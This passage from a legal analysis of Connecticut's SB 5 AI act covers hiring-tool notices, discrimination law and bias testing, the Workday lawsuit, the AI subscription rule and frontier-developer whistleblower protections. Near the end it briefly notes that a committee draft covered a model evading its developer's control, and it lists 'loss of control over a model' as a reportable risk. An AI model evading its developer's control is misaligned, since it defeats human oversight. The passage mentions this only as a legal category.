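Lawyers have not agreed on who is liable if the vendor then fails to send the notices. Dally and Stauss wrote that employers "remain ultimately responsible". Under ordinary contract law, someone who delegates a duty usually does stay liable for it. But the act contains no such rule, and sections 9 and 10 both begin with an exception for these contracts, which would have little effect if the employer's duty stayed the same. The act therefore probably releases the employer, but the text is not clear enough for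 an employer to stop checking that its vendor sends the notices.

The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, advised its members to review vendor contracts for disclosure duties, indemnification and audit rights. An indemnity would require the vendor to cover the employer's losses if the Attorney General sued the employer, and audit rights would let the employer confirm that applicants had received their notices.

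### Tools already running on October 1, 2027

SB 5's notice duty applies to an employer that "deploys" an automated employment-related decision technology on or after October 1, 2027. The act defines "deploy" as putting such a technology "into use". It has no separate rule for tools already in use by that date, such as one that an employer installed in March 2025 and is still using in November 2027.

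Harbor Tool could argue that it put RankWell into use once, in 2025, and has only kept using it since. "Put into use" normally describes a beginning, and the legislature could have written "uses" if it had meant to include tools already running. Marmor and colleagues followed the statutory wording closely in writing that the obligations apply to systems "deployed on or after October 1, 2027".

Other summaries treat the date as applying to use. The legislature's researchers referred to a deployer who "uses" the technology on or after October 1, 2027. Djuric described the duty in the same way, and Proskauer wrote that the vendor's duty covers tools "in use" in Connecticut on or after that date. None of them discusses older tools, so their wording is weak evidence that they had considered the problem.

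The structure of section 10 is better evidence. The section applies when an employer deploys a tool "to generate any output" for a decision "concerning an employee or applicant". That ties deployment to a decision about a particular person, which suggests that Harbor Tool puts RankWell into use each time it ranks applicants for a job. Counting only the installation as deployment would also have odd results. An employer that installed a ranker on September 30, 2027, would never have to send a notice, while a competitor that installed the same product a day later would have to notify every applicant.

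An employer should therefore expect the act to cover tools it already has. The argument for an exemption is reasonable, but it would be hard to maintain for long because vendors update online products frequently. A new version, or a decision to use the ranker for promotions as well as hiring, could count as putting a technology into use even on the narrow reading. Once an employer has to notify applicants about one tool, adding an older one to the same page takes little extra work.

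### A cure period of three months

The 60-day cure period in section 12 applies only to violations that occur on or before December 31, 2027. The duties begin on October 1, 2027, so only violations in the first 92 days qualify.

The Attorney General "may" send a notice of violation if he decides that a cure is possible. Hinckley Allen's *Connecticut Employers*, written before the governor signed the act, incorrectly says he must. An employer that relied on it could be sued without warning. The committee version also made the notice discretionary, but had no end date.

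The provision applies based on the date of the violation, not the date of the Attorney General's notice. If Harbor Tool failed to notify an applicant on December 20, 2027, it could receive a notice in February 2028 and have 60 days from then. A failure on January 3, 2028, would fall outside the provision, even if it was part of the same mistake. The Attorney General could still warn the company informally instead of suing.

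The act also gives no guidance on how an employer would cure a missing notice. Harbor Tool can add one to its application form for future applicants, but it cannot give advance notice of decisions it has already made. The Attorney General might accept the corrected form, ask the company to reconsider rejected applicants, or conclude that the past violations cannot be cured.

### Remote workers and out-of-state employers

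Proskauer wrote that the act applies to employers that do business in Connecticut, have employees there, or "accept job applications from Connecticut residents". On that reading, a Texas company with no other connection to the state would have to comply if it accepted a job application from a New Haven resident.

Under Section 7, a deployer must be "doing business in the state" and must also deploy the tool "in the state". Accepting an application does not replace either condition, so the section does not support Proskauer's view that it is enough. Proskauer's view is better supported for companies that have employees in Connecticut, since employing people there is good evidence of doing business there.

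The Texas company could reasonably argue that receiving one application is not doing business in Connecticut. That argument would be weaker if the company also sold to customers there or regularly recruited remote staff from the state. If it hired the New Haven applicant to work from home, it would have an employee in Connecticut, and the act would be much more likely to cover a tool that later scored that employee for promotion.

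A Massachusetts retailer with shops in Connecticut might have recruiters in Boston and run its applicant-ranking tool on servers in Virginia. The retailer clearly does business in Connecticut, and the better reading is that it also deploys the tool there when it ranks people in Connecticut for jobs in its Connecticut shops. It could claim that it uses the tool elsewhere, but if coverage depended on the location of the server or the recruiter, employers could avoid the act by moving either one.

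The act is also unclear about which applicants it protects. The notice is for an "applicant for employment in the state", which could mean an applicant who is in Connecticut or an applicant for a job there. Mintz says the interaction disclosure is owed to an applicant "in Connecticut", which suggests that the person's location matters. The definition of "substantial factor" refers to a decision about "an individual in the state". Dally and Stauss treat that individual as a Connecticut resident, but the act uses the word "resident" in its section on AI subscriptions and not here.

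The two readings of "applicant for employment in the state" give different results near the state line. Suppose a bank with branches in Connecticut and New York ranks applicants for its teller jobs. An applicant who lives in Stamford and wants a job in Manhattan is covered if the phrase refers to where the applicant is, while one who lives in New York and wants a job at the Stamford branch is covered if it refers to where the job is. The bank can avoid choosing between the readings by giving the notice to everyone who applies for a job in Connecticut or gives a Connecticut address.

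## Discrimination claims involving automated tools

A job applicant can bring a discrimination claim if an automated tool helped an employer reject them because of age, race or another protected trait. Applicants could already do this before the act. Sections 13 and 14 amended Connecticut's employment discrimination law from October 1, 2026, a year before employers have to send any notices about automated tools. An applicant who never receives a required notice cannot sue the employer over it.

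Under the new wording, using an AEDT (a tool whose output meaningfully alters an employment decision) is not a defense to a discrimination complaint against an employer. In deciding a complaint, a court or the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities may take into account any testing for bias, which checks whether a tool's results disadvantage a protected group.

### What the amendment changed

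Connecticut already barred employers and their agents from refusing to hire someone because of a protected trait, with no exception for software. Suppose a ranking tool marked down applicants with long careers, and an employer relied on it to reject a 58-year-old in August 2026. The employer could have argued that the tool was to blame, though that would probably have failed. The amended statute rules out that argument for a rejection in November 2026.

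The applicant still has to prove the claim, since the rule does not presume that an AEDT discriminates. The employer can dispute the figures or show that the screen measures a skill the job requires.

The statute's sentence on testing probably adds little to what a court could already consider. But employers can now cite it to show that their testing is relevant, and applicants can cite it when they ask to see the results.

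Section 13 covers race, color, religion, age, sex, gender identity, marital status, national origin, ancestry, disability, veteran status, and status as a victim of domestic violence, sexual assault or trafficking. Section 14 makes the same change for sexual orientation and civil union status, which Connecticut protects in a separate statute.

Both sections use the AEDT definition from the hiring-tool rules, but the definition matters little here. An employer whose software falls outside it would still have a weak argument if it blamed the software for discrimination.

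### Staffing firms and other employment agencies

The General Assembly added the new sentences only to the provisions on employers and left the neighboring provisions on employment agencies and unions unchanged. If a staffing agency uses a ranking tool to choose 20 machinists to refer to a factory, a rejected applicant could accuse the agency of discrimination but could not cite the no-defense rule. The provision on agencies never contained such a defense, though the agency might argue that the legislature deliberately left it open to agencies.

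The omission matters even less if the agency chooses staff on the factory's behalf. The employer provision covers acts by "the employer's agent", so the applicant could file a complaint against the factory. An agency that employs the machinists and sends them out on assignment is also an employer when it hires them.

### Who can complain, and how long they have

The discrimination statute covers anyone with at least one employee, as well as the state and its towns. The main federal laws apply only to employers with at least 15 employees, or 20 for age discrimination, so a ten-person firm in Hartford is subject to the state statute but not to those federal laws.

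Anyone who claims that a discriminatory practice harmed them can file a sworn complaint with the commission, with or without a lawyer. The deadline is normally 300 days after the discriminatory act. The commission can try to settle the case, investigate it and hold a hearing. A complainant who wants to go to court must file with the commission first. They can normally request a release after 180 days, and once they receive it, they have 90 days to sue.

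Some applicants will run out of time to complain before they learn about a tool, because employers don't yet have to tell them. An applicant rejected on December 1, 2026, has until September 27, 2027, to complain, four days before employers have to start telling applicants about their tools. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cited experts who thought there could be few lawsuits partly because applicants don't know about the software.

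The commission can order an employer to stop the practice and to hire the applicant with back pay. A court can also award compensation, punitive damages and attorney's fees.

### A screen that passes 30% of men and 20% of women

Suppose Harbor Tool, the invented manufacturer from the hiring-tool example, runs its ranker on applications from 200 men and 200 women. The ranker passes 60 men (30%) and 40 women (20%) on to a recruiter. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.67.

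Under a 1978 federal guideline, agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a screen disadvantages a group. Harbor Tool's ranker passed 40 women and would have had to pass 48 to reach 0.8.

The ratio can mislead because it ignores how many people applied. A statistician would also ask how often chance would produce such a gap if men and women were equally likely to pass. The ranker passed 100 of 400 people overall, or 25%. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 4.3 percentage points. The 10-point gap is 2.3 times that. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 2% of the time. Federal courts have often treated gaps of more than two or three standard errors as hard to attribute to chance.

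| Applicants in each group | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 (30%) | 4 (20%) | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 60 (30%) | 40 (20%) | 0.67 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 (30%) | 2,700 (27%) | 0.90 | 4.7 |

A selection-rate ratio of 0.67 could easily be due to chance when each group has only 20 applicants. With 10,000 applicants in each group, a screen can satisfy the four-fifths guideline even though the difference in selection rates is almost certainly not due to chance.

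The act adopts neither measure, so a ratio of 0.85 doesn't protect an employer in Connecticut, and a ratio of 0.67 doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

Federal law has traditionally handled unintended discrimination in three steps (Knappenberger, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News, 2026). First, the applicant shows that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer can then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. Even if it does, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Connecticut courts often look to federal precedent in these cases. Harbor Tool might argue that machinists need recent experience, and a rejected woman might reply that a practical skills test would find equally good machinists with a smaller gap between men and women.

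### The federal guideline's uncertain future

The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted them in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity but not age or disability.

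The Trump administration is dismantling these guidelines. According to Knappenberger, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on June 9, 2026, that they are unconstitutional because they "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making". The federal government's personnel agency, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations.

The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026, with the rescission taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

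Rescinding the guidelines would not change the Connecticut act, which never mentions them, or repeal federal law on unintended discrimination. As Burrows, a former EEOC chair, wrote in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), the Civil Rights Act itself contains those protections, and they apply to AI. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind courts. If the EEOC pursues fewer cases of unintended discrimination, more applicants may take theirs to the Connecticut commission. State courts may eventually have to decide whether to follow a narrower federal reading of the law.

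### Why testing is evidence and not a safe harbor

The commission or court "may" consider an employer's testing of its tool, so it can give that testing no weight. The act does not presume that an employer acted lawfully because it tested, and it does not reduce the damages the employer owes.

Ogletree Deakins and Boudjalis, in *Connecticut's New AI Law*, both call testing a "mitigating factor". The act does not use that term, and the term is misleading because test results can also hurt the employer. In May, before the governor signed the act, Schwartz wrote more accurately that testing does not create a safe harbor.

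The act lists the "quality, efficacy, recency and scope" of the testing or other efforts, their results, and the response to them. It does not define or rank these terms.

Suppose Harbor Tool tested the ranker only once, in March 2025, on the résumés of the 40 machinists it then employed, and found no gap between men and women. That test is old, and it left out everyone the ranker had rejected. A recent test of all 400 applicants would be better evidence, even if it found a gap, provided that Harbor Tool acted on the result. For example, if it discovered that the ranker penalizes breaks in employment, it could have the vendor remove that factor and then repeat the test.

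The value of testing also depends on the claim. If an applicant alleges that Harbor Tool meant to exclude women, regular testing suggests it did not. If the claim is that the ranker disadvantages women, even unintentionally, good intentions are not a defense, and the test results and what the company did about them matter more.

### Testing now and the risk of a bad result

Schwartz advised employers to get bias-test results and summaries of the methods from their vendors, and to document any corrective action. Boudjalis recommended "proactive bias audits", though she was writing for DCI, a consultancy that invites employers to ask it about AI compliance. Ogletree Deakins more cautiously suggested that employers assess whether they needed an audit.

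A vendor's results are a useful start, but they may combine many employers' applicants and settings, so they cannot show how the ranker performs on machinists in New Haven.

The main argument against testing is that a bad result may become evidence against the employer. If Harbor Tool learns of the 0.67 ratio in January and is still using the same screen in June, an applicant's lawyer will argue that it ignored the result and knowingly kept a discriminatory tool.

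That protects an employer less than it seems to, because an applicant's expert can calculate the gap from the application records even if Harbor Tool doesn't.

Age discrimination is harder for both employers and applicants to test for, because Connecticut still generally bars employers from asking for an applicant's age, birth date or graduation dates on an initial application. Harbor Tool could look at the ages of the people it hired, but those would not show the ages of the applicants the ranker rejected.

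Federal law also limits how employers can respond to a bad result. They cannot adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex, so Harbor Tool cannot add points to women's scores. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out the results of firefighters' promotion exams because white candidates had done better than Black candidates. The city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for discrimination. The Court still allowed employers to consider fairness while designing a test, before anyone takes it.

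The best time to test a ranker is therefore before it affects real applicants. Testing a tool already in use is still usually better than not testing it, if the employer is prepared to change or drop the tool. Testing and then doing nothing is worse than not testing at all, so before ordering a test, managers should decide who will act on the results.

### What legal privilege protects

If an employer has its lawyer commission the test in order to get legal advice, attorney-client privilege may keep the analysis out of a lawsuit. The privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so an applicant could still obtain Harbor Tool's records and count the men and women who passed. Sending a routine business audit through a lawyer does not make it privileged.

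Keeping a test privileged also conflicts with using it as a defense. An employer that wants the commission to consider its testing has to disclose it, and a court may then order the employer to release related documents. If Harbor Tool presented favorable results from a May test, it would struggle to withhold unfavorable results from March.

A business could instead start with a privileged review, fix any problems, and then commission a separate test that it is willing to disclose. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because an applicant might still argue that disclosing the later test waived privilege over the earlier review.

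### Vendor liability and the Workday case

The no-defense rule applies to complaints against employers, but an applicant may also want to sue the company that made the tool. Connecticut's discrimination statute already barred anyone from aiding or abetting a discriminatory employment practice. That ban could cover a vendor, though the act does not settle whether supplying a tool that ranks applicants counts as aiding or abetting.

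The leading case on vendor liability is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit filed in California in 2023. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software discriminated against applicants based on race, age and disability. He claims that Workday acted as the employers' agent, not that it was the employer, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The court let the claims proceed in July 2024.

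On May 16, 2025, the court preliminarily certified a nationwide group of applicants for the age claim. This was not a finding of discrimination, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the step had only a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have joined.

In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also allowed a claim that the software screened out people using signs of disability such as gaps in their work history, Claims Journal reported. Lin held that applicants outside California could sue under California law because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. An out-of-state applicant could cite this reasoning against a vendor based in Connecticut, although the ruling does not interpret Connecticut law. Workday says that the claims are false and that its tools consider only job qualifications.

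On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to reject the proposed classes and break up the group bringing age claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argued that employers made the hiring decisions and that each customer turned on and configured the features. It also said no evidence showed that its AI had scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. It added that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

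Applicants in Connecticut could have the same difficulty proving that a tool scored them. From October 2027, the written notice will have to give the tool's trade name, which would at least identify the product an employer was using.

The court will hear Workday's motion and the plaintiffs' request for class certification on March 9, 2027. It has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

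## Companies selling AI subscriptions to consumers

Since October 1, 2026, companies that make popular image, audio or video generators have had to give Connecticut consumers written notice of a subscription's key terms, including any usage limits, and receive their written acceptance before charging them.

This duty began as section 1 of the CART Act, but that section never took effect. On June 2, six days after signing the act, Governor Lamont signed a consumer protection bill, HB 5222, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). The bill, now Public Act 26-100, repealed section 1 immediately and replaced it with a narrower rule in section 46.

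Section 1 would have covered a business of any size that sold Connecticut residents a subscription to a product that "uses or incorporates" AI. Section 46 covers only companies that produce a generative AI system with more than one million users a month. A start-up with 300 paying subscribers had to prepare for section 1 in late May, but a week later it had no subscription duty.

### Advice that describes the repealed rule

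Davis Polk (2026) wrote that the act "appears to be the first state law" aimed at AI subscriptions, and advised companies that sell them to update their sign-up and renewal disclosures before October 1. It described section 1 without mentioning HB 5222, so a small seller that followed its advice would have done work the law no longer required. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also described the broad rule in May, when it was still current.

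Of sections 1 and 46 of SB 5, only section 46 applies, because section 67 of HB 5222, in the amendment published by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), repeals section 1 "from passage". Wiggin and Dana's *2026 Legislative Session* (2026) lists the two sections as separate duties that both begin on October 1, which would leave small sellers covered by section 1.

The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) calls the two rules "substantially similar". That description fits the contents of the notice, which barely changed, but not the range of businesses that have to send it. Subscription Insider's *Connecticut Requires Written Acceptance for Certain AI Subscription Renewals* (2026), a trade article from July 22, more accurately says that a much narrower rule replaced the first. Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Extends AI Regulation to Subscriptions*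 (2026), a post by lawyers at Covington, also describes the current version and calls it the first AI-specific subscription law they have seen.

### Which products the rule covers

A company has duties under section 46 if it does business in Connecticut and meets all of these conditions:

- it "creates, codes or otherwise produces" a generative AI system
- the system has more than one million users a month
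- consumers can use the system for personal purposes
- the company offers the system to consumers under a paid subscription

Section 46 and the act's media rules both define a generative AI system as technology that uses machine learning to generate images, audio or video. The table shows how the old and new rules apply to four hypothetical products, each with several million users.

| Product | Repealed section 1 | Section 46 |
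|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that writes text and creates images | Covered | Covered |
| Photo editor that generates new backgrounds | Covered | Covered if the seller produces the generating system |
| Fitness app that uses AI to adjust a written exercise plan | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Streaming service that uses AI to recommend films | Covered | Probably not covered |

The streaming service selects existing films, so it doesn't generate video. The rule could apply to the service if it used AI to dub films into other languages, because dubbing creates new audio. The rule could also apply to the fitness app if it added a synthetic voice that talks users through each exercise.

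The photo editor is harder to classify if its seller licenses the image model from another company. The definition covers "any technology" that uses machine learning to generate images, which could describe the editing app as well as the model inside it. A seller that wrote the app would be taking a risk by arguing that the other company produced the generative system.

A company that only resells someone else's chatbot has a better argument that it doesn't owe customers a notice. A phone company that adds a chatbot subscription to its phone plans, for example, hasn't created or coded anything. The chatbot's maker may not owe those customers a notice either, because a "subscription" is an agreement between the maker and the consumer, and these customers have an agreement only with the phone company.

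The second half of the definition says that generative systems include "any system utilizing deep learning, natural language processing" or similar techniques. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research treats these techniques as examples of how a system might generate media. This is the more sensible reading because, taken alone, the words would cover the streaming service's recommendations and most other modern AI, and the reference to images, audio and video would have no purpose.

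A chatbot that produces only text is probably outside the rule for the same reason. The best argument for including it is that the notice must cover limits on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure usage. Legislators were evidently thinking about chatbots, but they may not have meant to include text-only ones, since a chatbot that also creates images can have a token limit too.

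### Counting to one million

As under the media rules, the million users can live anywhere and don't have to be paying customers. A chatbot with 1.2 million users is over the limit even if only 20,000 of them subscribe and 200 live in Connecticut.

Section 46 does not specify whether to count users by a monthly average or by the most recent month. A product that usually has 900,000 users might reach 1.1 million in December and fall back in January. On the plain wording, its maker would have to send notices for subscriptions sold or renewed in December, and continuing to send them would be easier than stopping and restarting.

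The law also leaves unclear which users to count when the generator is one feature of a larger product. Suppose the fitness app has two million users but only 300,000 turn on the synthetic voice. The text counts users of the "generative artificial intelligence system", which suggests the smaller figure. The maker would need records that separate the two groups, and the argument for the smaller figure would be weaker if the voice were on by default.

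### A resident who buys for a small business

Section 1 defined a consumer as any individual who lived in Connecticut, so a florist who bought a chatbot in her own name to write invoices would have counted. Section 46 instead uses the definition in the state's privacy act, which excludes anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context". The florist is therefore not a consumer when she buys the chatbot for her shop. An employee who pays for a subscription with a personal card and expenses it is probably not a consumer either.

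It is less certain whether the florist is a consumer if they use the subscription both to write invoices and to plan family holidays. The privacy act's definition also excludes owners and employees whose dealings with a company occur "solely" within their business role. The word "solely" suggests that someone who also has a personal reason to subscribe is still a consumer, although the exclusion for people acting in a commercial context doesn't contain that word.

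The seller usually can't tell from a $20 card payment how a customer plans to use the product. It could ask every customer, but giving the notice to everyone in Connecticut who buys a personal plan is simpler.

### What the first notice must say

The notice for a new subscription must give "a reasonable consumer" enough material information to decide whether to buy or keep the subscription, including information on two required subjects.

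The first thing the notice must cover is any limit the provider may impose on quantity or quality. Section 46 adds three examples that section 1 did not have: limits on tokens, images generated or modified, and transcription services. A limit on quality could be a switch to a weaker model after heavy use. The notice must also cover limits the provider may impose because of the customer's conduct, such as suspending an account for password sharing.

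The second is whether the provider has discretion to cut off access to any function of the system, or reduce its quantity or quality.

Suppose an invented assistant called Larkspur, which creates images as well as text, has several million users and costs $20 a month. Its notice could read:

> Larkspur Plus costs $20 a month and renews each month until you cancel. You can send up to 100 messages and create up to 20 images a day. If you reach the message limit, a simpler model will answer you until midnight. We may restrict or suspend your account if you share your password or use Larkspur to send spam. We may also lower these limits, remove features or change the model during your subscription.

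The list of required subjects doesn't include price or renewal, but both are plainly key terms that a reasonable consumer would want to know.

Some providers have no fixed cap but slow down heavy users when servers are busy. They must disclose this, because the duty covers limits that a provider "may impose". Larkspur could explain that its limits vary with demand and give a typical range. Unlike the act's rules on hiring tools, Section 46 has no exception for trade secrets, so a provider can't keep its limits vague by claiming they are trade secrets.

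The rule gives providers a reason to claim as much discretion as possible. Larkspur can satisfy the requirement to disclose discretion with a sentence that lets it change anything at any time, though customers learn little from it about what is likely to happen. Such broad wording also shortens later notices, because a renewal notice has to mention discretion only if it is new or has changed.

### Acceptance in writing

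The customer must give the provider a "written notice" accepting the key terms. Subscription Insider pointed out that the law does not specify a screen, a process or button wording. A click should be enough, since federal law generally gives electronic signatures the same effect as handwritten ones, and nothing in section 46 suggests that legislators wanted the notice to be on paper.

How customers accept the limits matters more. If Larkspur puts its limits on page 14 of its terms of service and asks customers to tick a box beside a link, it can say that it disclosed the limits in writing. The Attorney General could reply that a notice nobody is likely to read does not "enable a reasonable consumer to decide". Larkspur could easily avoid this dispute by showing the short notice above the payment button, with a box that says "I accept these limits".

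### A subscription from September to November

Suppose a customer in Hartford subscribed to Larkspur on September 10, 2026, with a cap of 100 messages a day. Section 46 had not yet taken effect, so it did not require Larkspur to give the customer notice or get written acceptance.

The subscription renewed on October 10. Section 46 forbids providers from renewing a subscription or collecting a renewal fee without notice and acceptance, and it has no exception for subscriptions that began before October 1. Larkspur therefore had to consider existing customers as well as new ones.

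A renewal notice must include at least any limit or discretion that is new or has changed since the previous term. Larkspur had none to report in October, but the general duty to disclose the "key terms and conditions" also applies to renewals. If the September checkout had clearly stated the cap and Larkspur's right to change it, and the customer had clicked to accept, Larkspur could argue it had already met that duty. If the checkout had only linked to general terms, it was safer to send the full notice in October and ask for acceptance before charging the $20.

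Larkspur then lowered the cap to 60 messages a day, starting with the November 10 renewal. It had to disclose the new cap and get the customer's acceptance before renewing. If the customer did not respond, Larkspur could not charge them on the new terms. It could end the paid plan or offer to keep the old cap for another month.

The answer is less clear if Larkspur lowered the cap on November 3, in the middle of a paid month. Section 46 applies when a subscription starts or renews, so it doesn't require a notice on the day of the change. At the November 10 renewal, Larkspur might argue that the new term changed nothing because the cap was already 60. But that reading would let any provider avoid renewal notices by making its changes a week before renewal. A better reading is that the new term's limits should be compared with those the customer accepted for the old term, in which case Larkspur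 still had to disclose the lower cap.

The duty also covers improvements. Raising a limit from 100 messages to 150 means the limit is "modified", so Larkspur would have to tell customers. It might therefore announce increases the same way as reductions, with a message that the customer must accept.

### Whether every renewal needs a new acceptance

If every renewal needed a new click, monthly subscribers would have to accept the terms 12 times a year and annual subscribers once. Anyone who forgot would lose the service.

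The wording supports this strict reading because the ban on charging without acceptance expressly includes renewals. Subscription Insider also tells providers that they can't renew a covered subscription until they have given the required notice and received acceptance.

The history of SB 5 supports the same reading. On April 2, the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026) summarized the subscription rule as requiring only a notice from the provider. By April 22, after the Senate had amended the bill, the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) described the rule as also requiring the consumer to accept in writing. The earlier version already applied to renewals, so legislators very likely had renewals in mind when they added the acceptance requirement.

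The main argument against the strict reading is the verb tense: a provider may renew if it "has provided" a notice and the consumer "has provided" an acceptance. Someone who accepted a cap of 100 messages in October has still accepted it in December if the cap is the same. The renewal notice fits this reading because it lists only changes. If nothing has changed, the strict reading would require a customer to accept a notice that might contain no new information.

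The more workable reading is that a customer's acceptance lasts until the key terms change, so customers would still have to accept again whenever a company lowers a cap. But the text does not clearly support this reading, and section 46 doesn't require any agency to write regulations that could settle the question.

Larkspur could reduce the risk by asking customers at sign-up to accept the same terms for every renewal until a limit or Larkspur's discretion changes. That would not satisfy the strict reading, but it would give Larkspur a written acceptance that mentions renewals. It could also delay changes to its limits and make them together, so that customers would have to respond only once or twice a year.

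That would constrain how these companies work. PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI’s Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* (2026) described plans that combine monthly fees with token allowances, image limits and model tiers, all of which can change quickly when a provider releases a new model or runs short of computing capacity.

### The automatic-renewal rules

Connecticut's new automatic-renewal rules took effect on July 1, 2026, three months before section 46. According to *'Click to cancel' rule now protects CT consumers from auto-renewal* (Lockhart, 2026), they make it easier for residents to cancel subscriptions and memberships. Section 46, by contrast, mostly concerns what customers receive for their money.

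Both sets of rules apply to a product like Larkspur, which renews automatically and generates images. The streaming service and the fitness app in the earlier table are still subject to the automatic-renewal rules, even though section 46 doesn't cover them. A one-year Larkspur plan that ends without renewing would fall outside the automatic-renewal rules. But Inside Privacy noted that section 46's definition of "subscription" doesn't appear to be limited to plans that renew automatically, so the maker would still owe the first notice.

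A provider that complies with the automatic-renewal rules must still comply with section 46. A customer who agrees to a monthly charge has not necessarily accepted a cap of 100 messages. One checkout screen can cover both if it states the price, the renewal date, the limits and how to cancel. When a cap changes, Larkspur could put a cancel button beside the accept button so that customers who dislike the new limit can easily cancel.

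### No time to fix a mistake

Unlike the act's rules on hiring tools, section 46 has no cure period. If Larkspur charged its Connecticut customers on October 10 without a notice, sending one on October 11 would not undo the violation. Only the Attorney General can enforce the rule, as an unfair trade practice, and might decide not to sue if Larkspur refunded the payments and asked customers for their acceptance.

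### Changes at the checkout

Section 46 was written for sellers like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The published commentary on the rule explains what providers must do but does not document how any of these companies changed its terms or checkout for Connecticut. Subscription Insider's article names no provider that had done so, but it appeared ten weeks before the rule began, when a company could still have been working on its checkout.

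Section 46 doesn't require providers to publish their notices or file them with the state, so outsiders can have difficulty checking compliance. A provider might show the notice only to customers with a Connecticut billing address, or add it to every American checkout without mentioning Connecticut. The most direct evidence would be the screens and renewal emails that Connecticut subscribers saw before and after October 1. A statement in the terms of service that "usage limits may apply" would be weak evidence, because it could have been there for years and doesn't show that the customer accepted any particular limit.

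## Large AI developers, media generators and suppliers to state agencies

Three more parts of the act took effect on October 1, 2026, and they affect few ordinary businesses. Section 2 protects whistleblowers at companies that train the largest AI models. Section 15 requires makers of popular image, audio and video generators to mark what their systems produce. Section 38 restricts how state agencies, and entities acting for them, use AI.

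### Who counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer trains, or intends to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 29 days to perform that many.

Operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count toward the threshold. If a developer uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations to train a model and another 0.3 × 10^26 to improve its reasoning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 passes the threshold, even though neither stage does alone.

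The count is less clear when one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it. A medical software company might download a model that another developer trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, then fine-tune it with 10^22. Because the definition includes computing power "used for original training", a literal reader could add the two amounts. The better reading counts only the software company's own computing, since the definition covers a person who "uses, or intends to use" more than the threshold amount. Under the literal reading, a small firm could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a downloaded model.

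CBIA, the state's main business association, supports the narrow reading. In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (May 8, 2026), it said it had worked with lawmakers to limit the section to "primarily large, well-capitalized companies".

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the most plausible examples. A well-funded start-up could also qualify before it has trained anything, because intending to train such a model is enough. A foreign laboratory that publishes its models for free download, and has no staff or customers in Connecticut, could argue that it doesn't do business there.

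### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of two things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
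- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it

These conditions exclude some serious harms. If a model ran 200 separate scams that cost victims $10 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but the developer could argue that no single incident passed $1 billion. A cyberattack must involve both unauthorized access and damage to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so secretly copying a bank's files would not qualify, though it might count as theft. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

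The committee version that the Connecticut General Assembly published in April also covered incidents in which a model evaded the control of its developer or user, but the final act does not. If a model escaped its developer's control and caused a fatal industrial accident, without carrying out a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, the accident would probably fall outside the definition.

The definition also uses the term "frontier model", which the act never defines. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* notes that Connecticut put the computing threshold in its definition of the developer, whereas California put it in its definition of the model. It is therefore unclear whether a smaller model from the same developer counts as a frontier model. The ordinary meaning of "frontier" suggests that it doesn't, but an employee who reported a danger from a smaller model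 could argue that it does.

### Which employees the act protects

Section 2 bars a frontier developer from having any rule, policy or contract that allows it to punish staff for making certain reports, and it protects two overlapping groups of staff.

All of a frontier developer's employees are protected when they make reports that Connecticut's general whistleblower law already covers. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, these include reports of suspected illegal conduct to the authorities, which can be federal or state under the definitions in Counsel Stack's *Conn. Gen. Stat. § 31-51m*.

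"Covered employees" have further protection for reporting dangers that may be legal. They are the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing any of these risks:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that causes death, injury or property damage
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control over a model that results in death or injury
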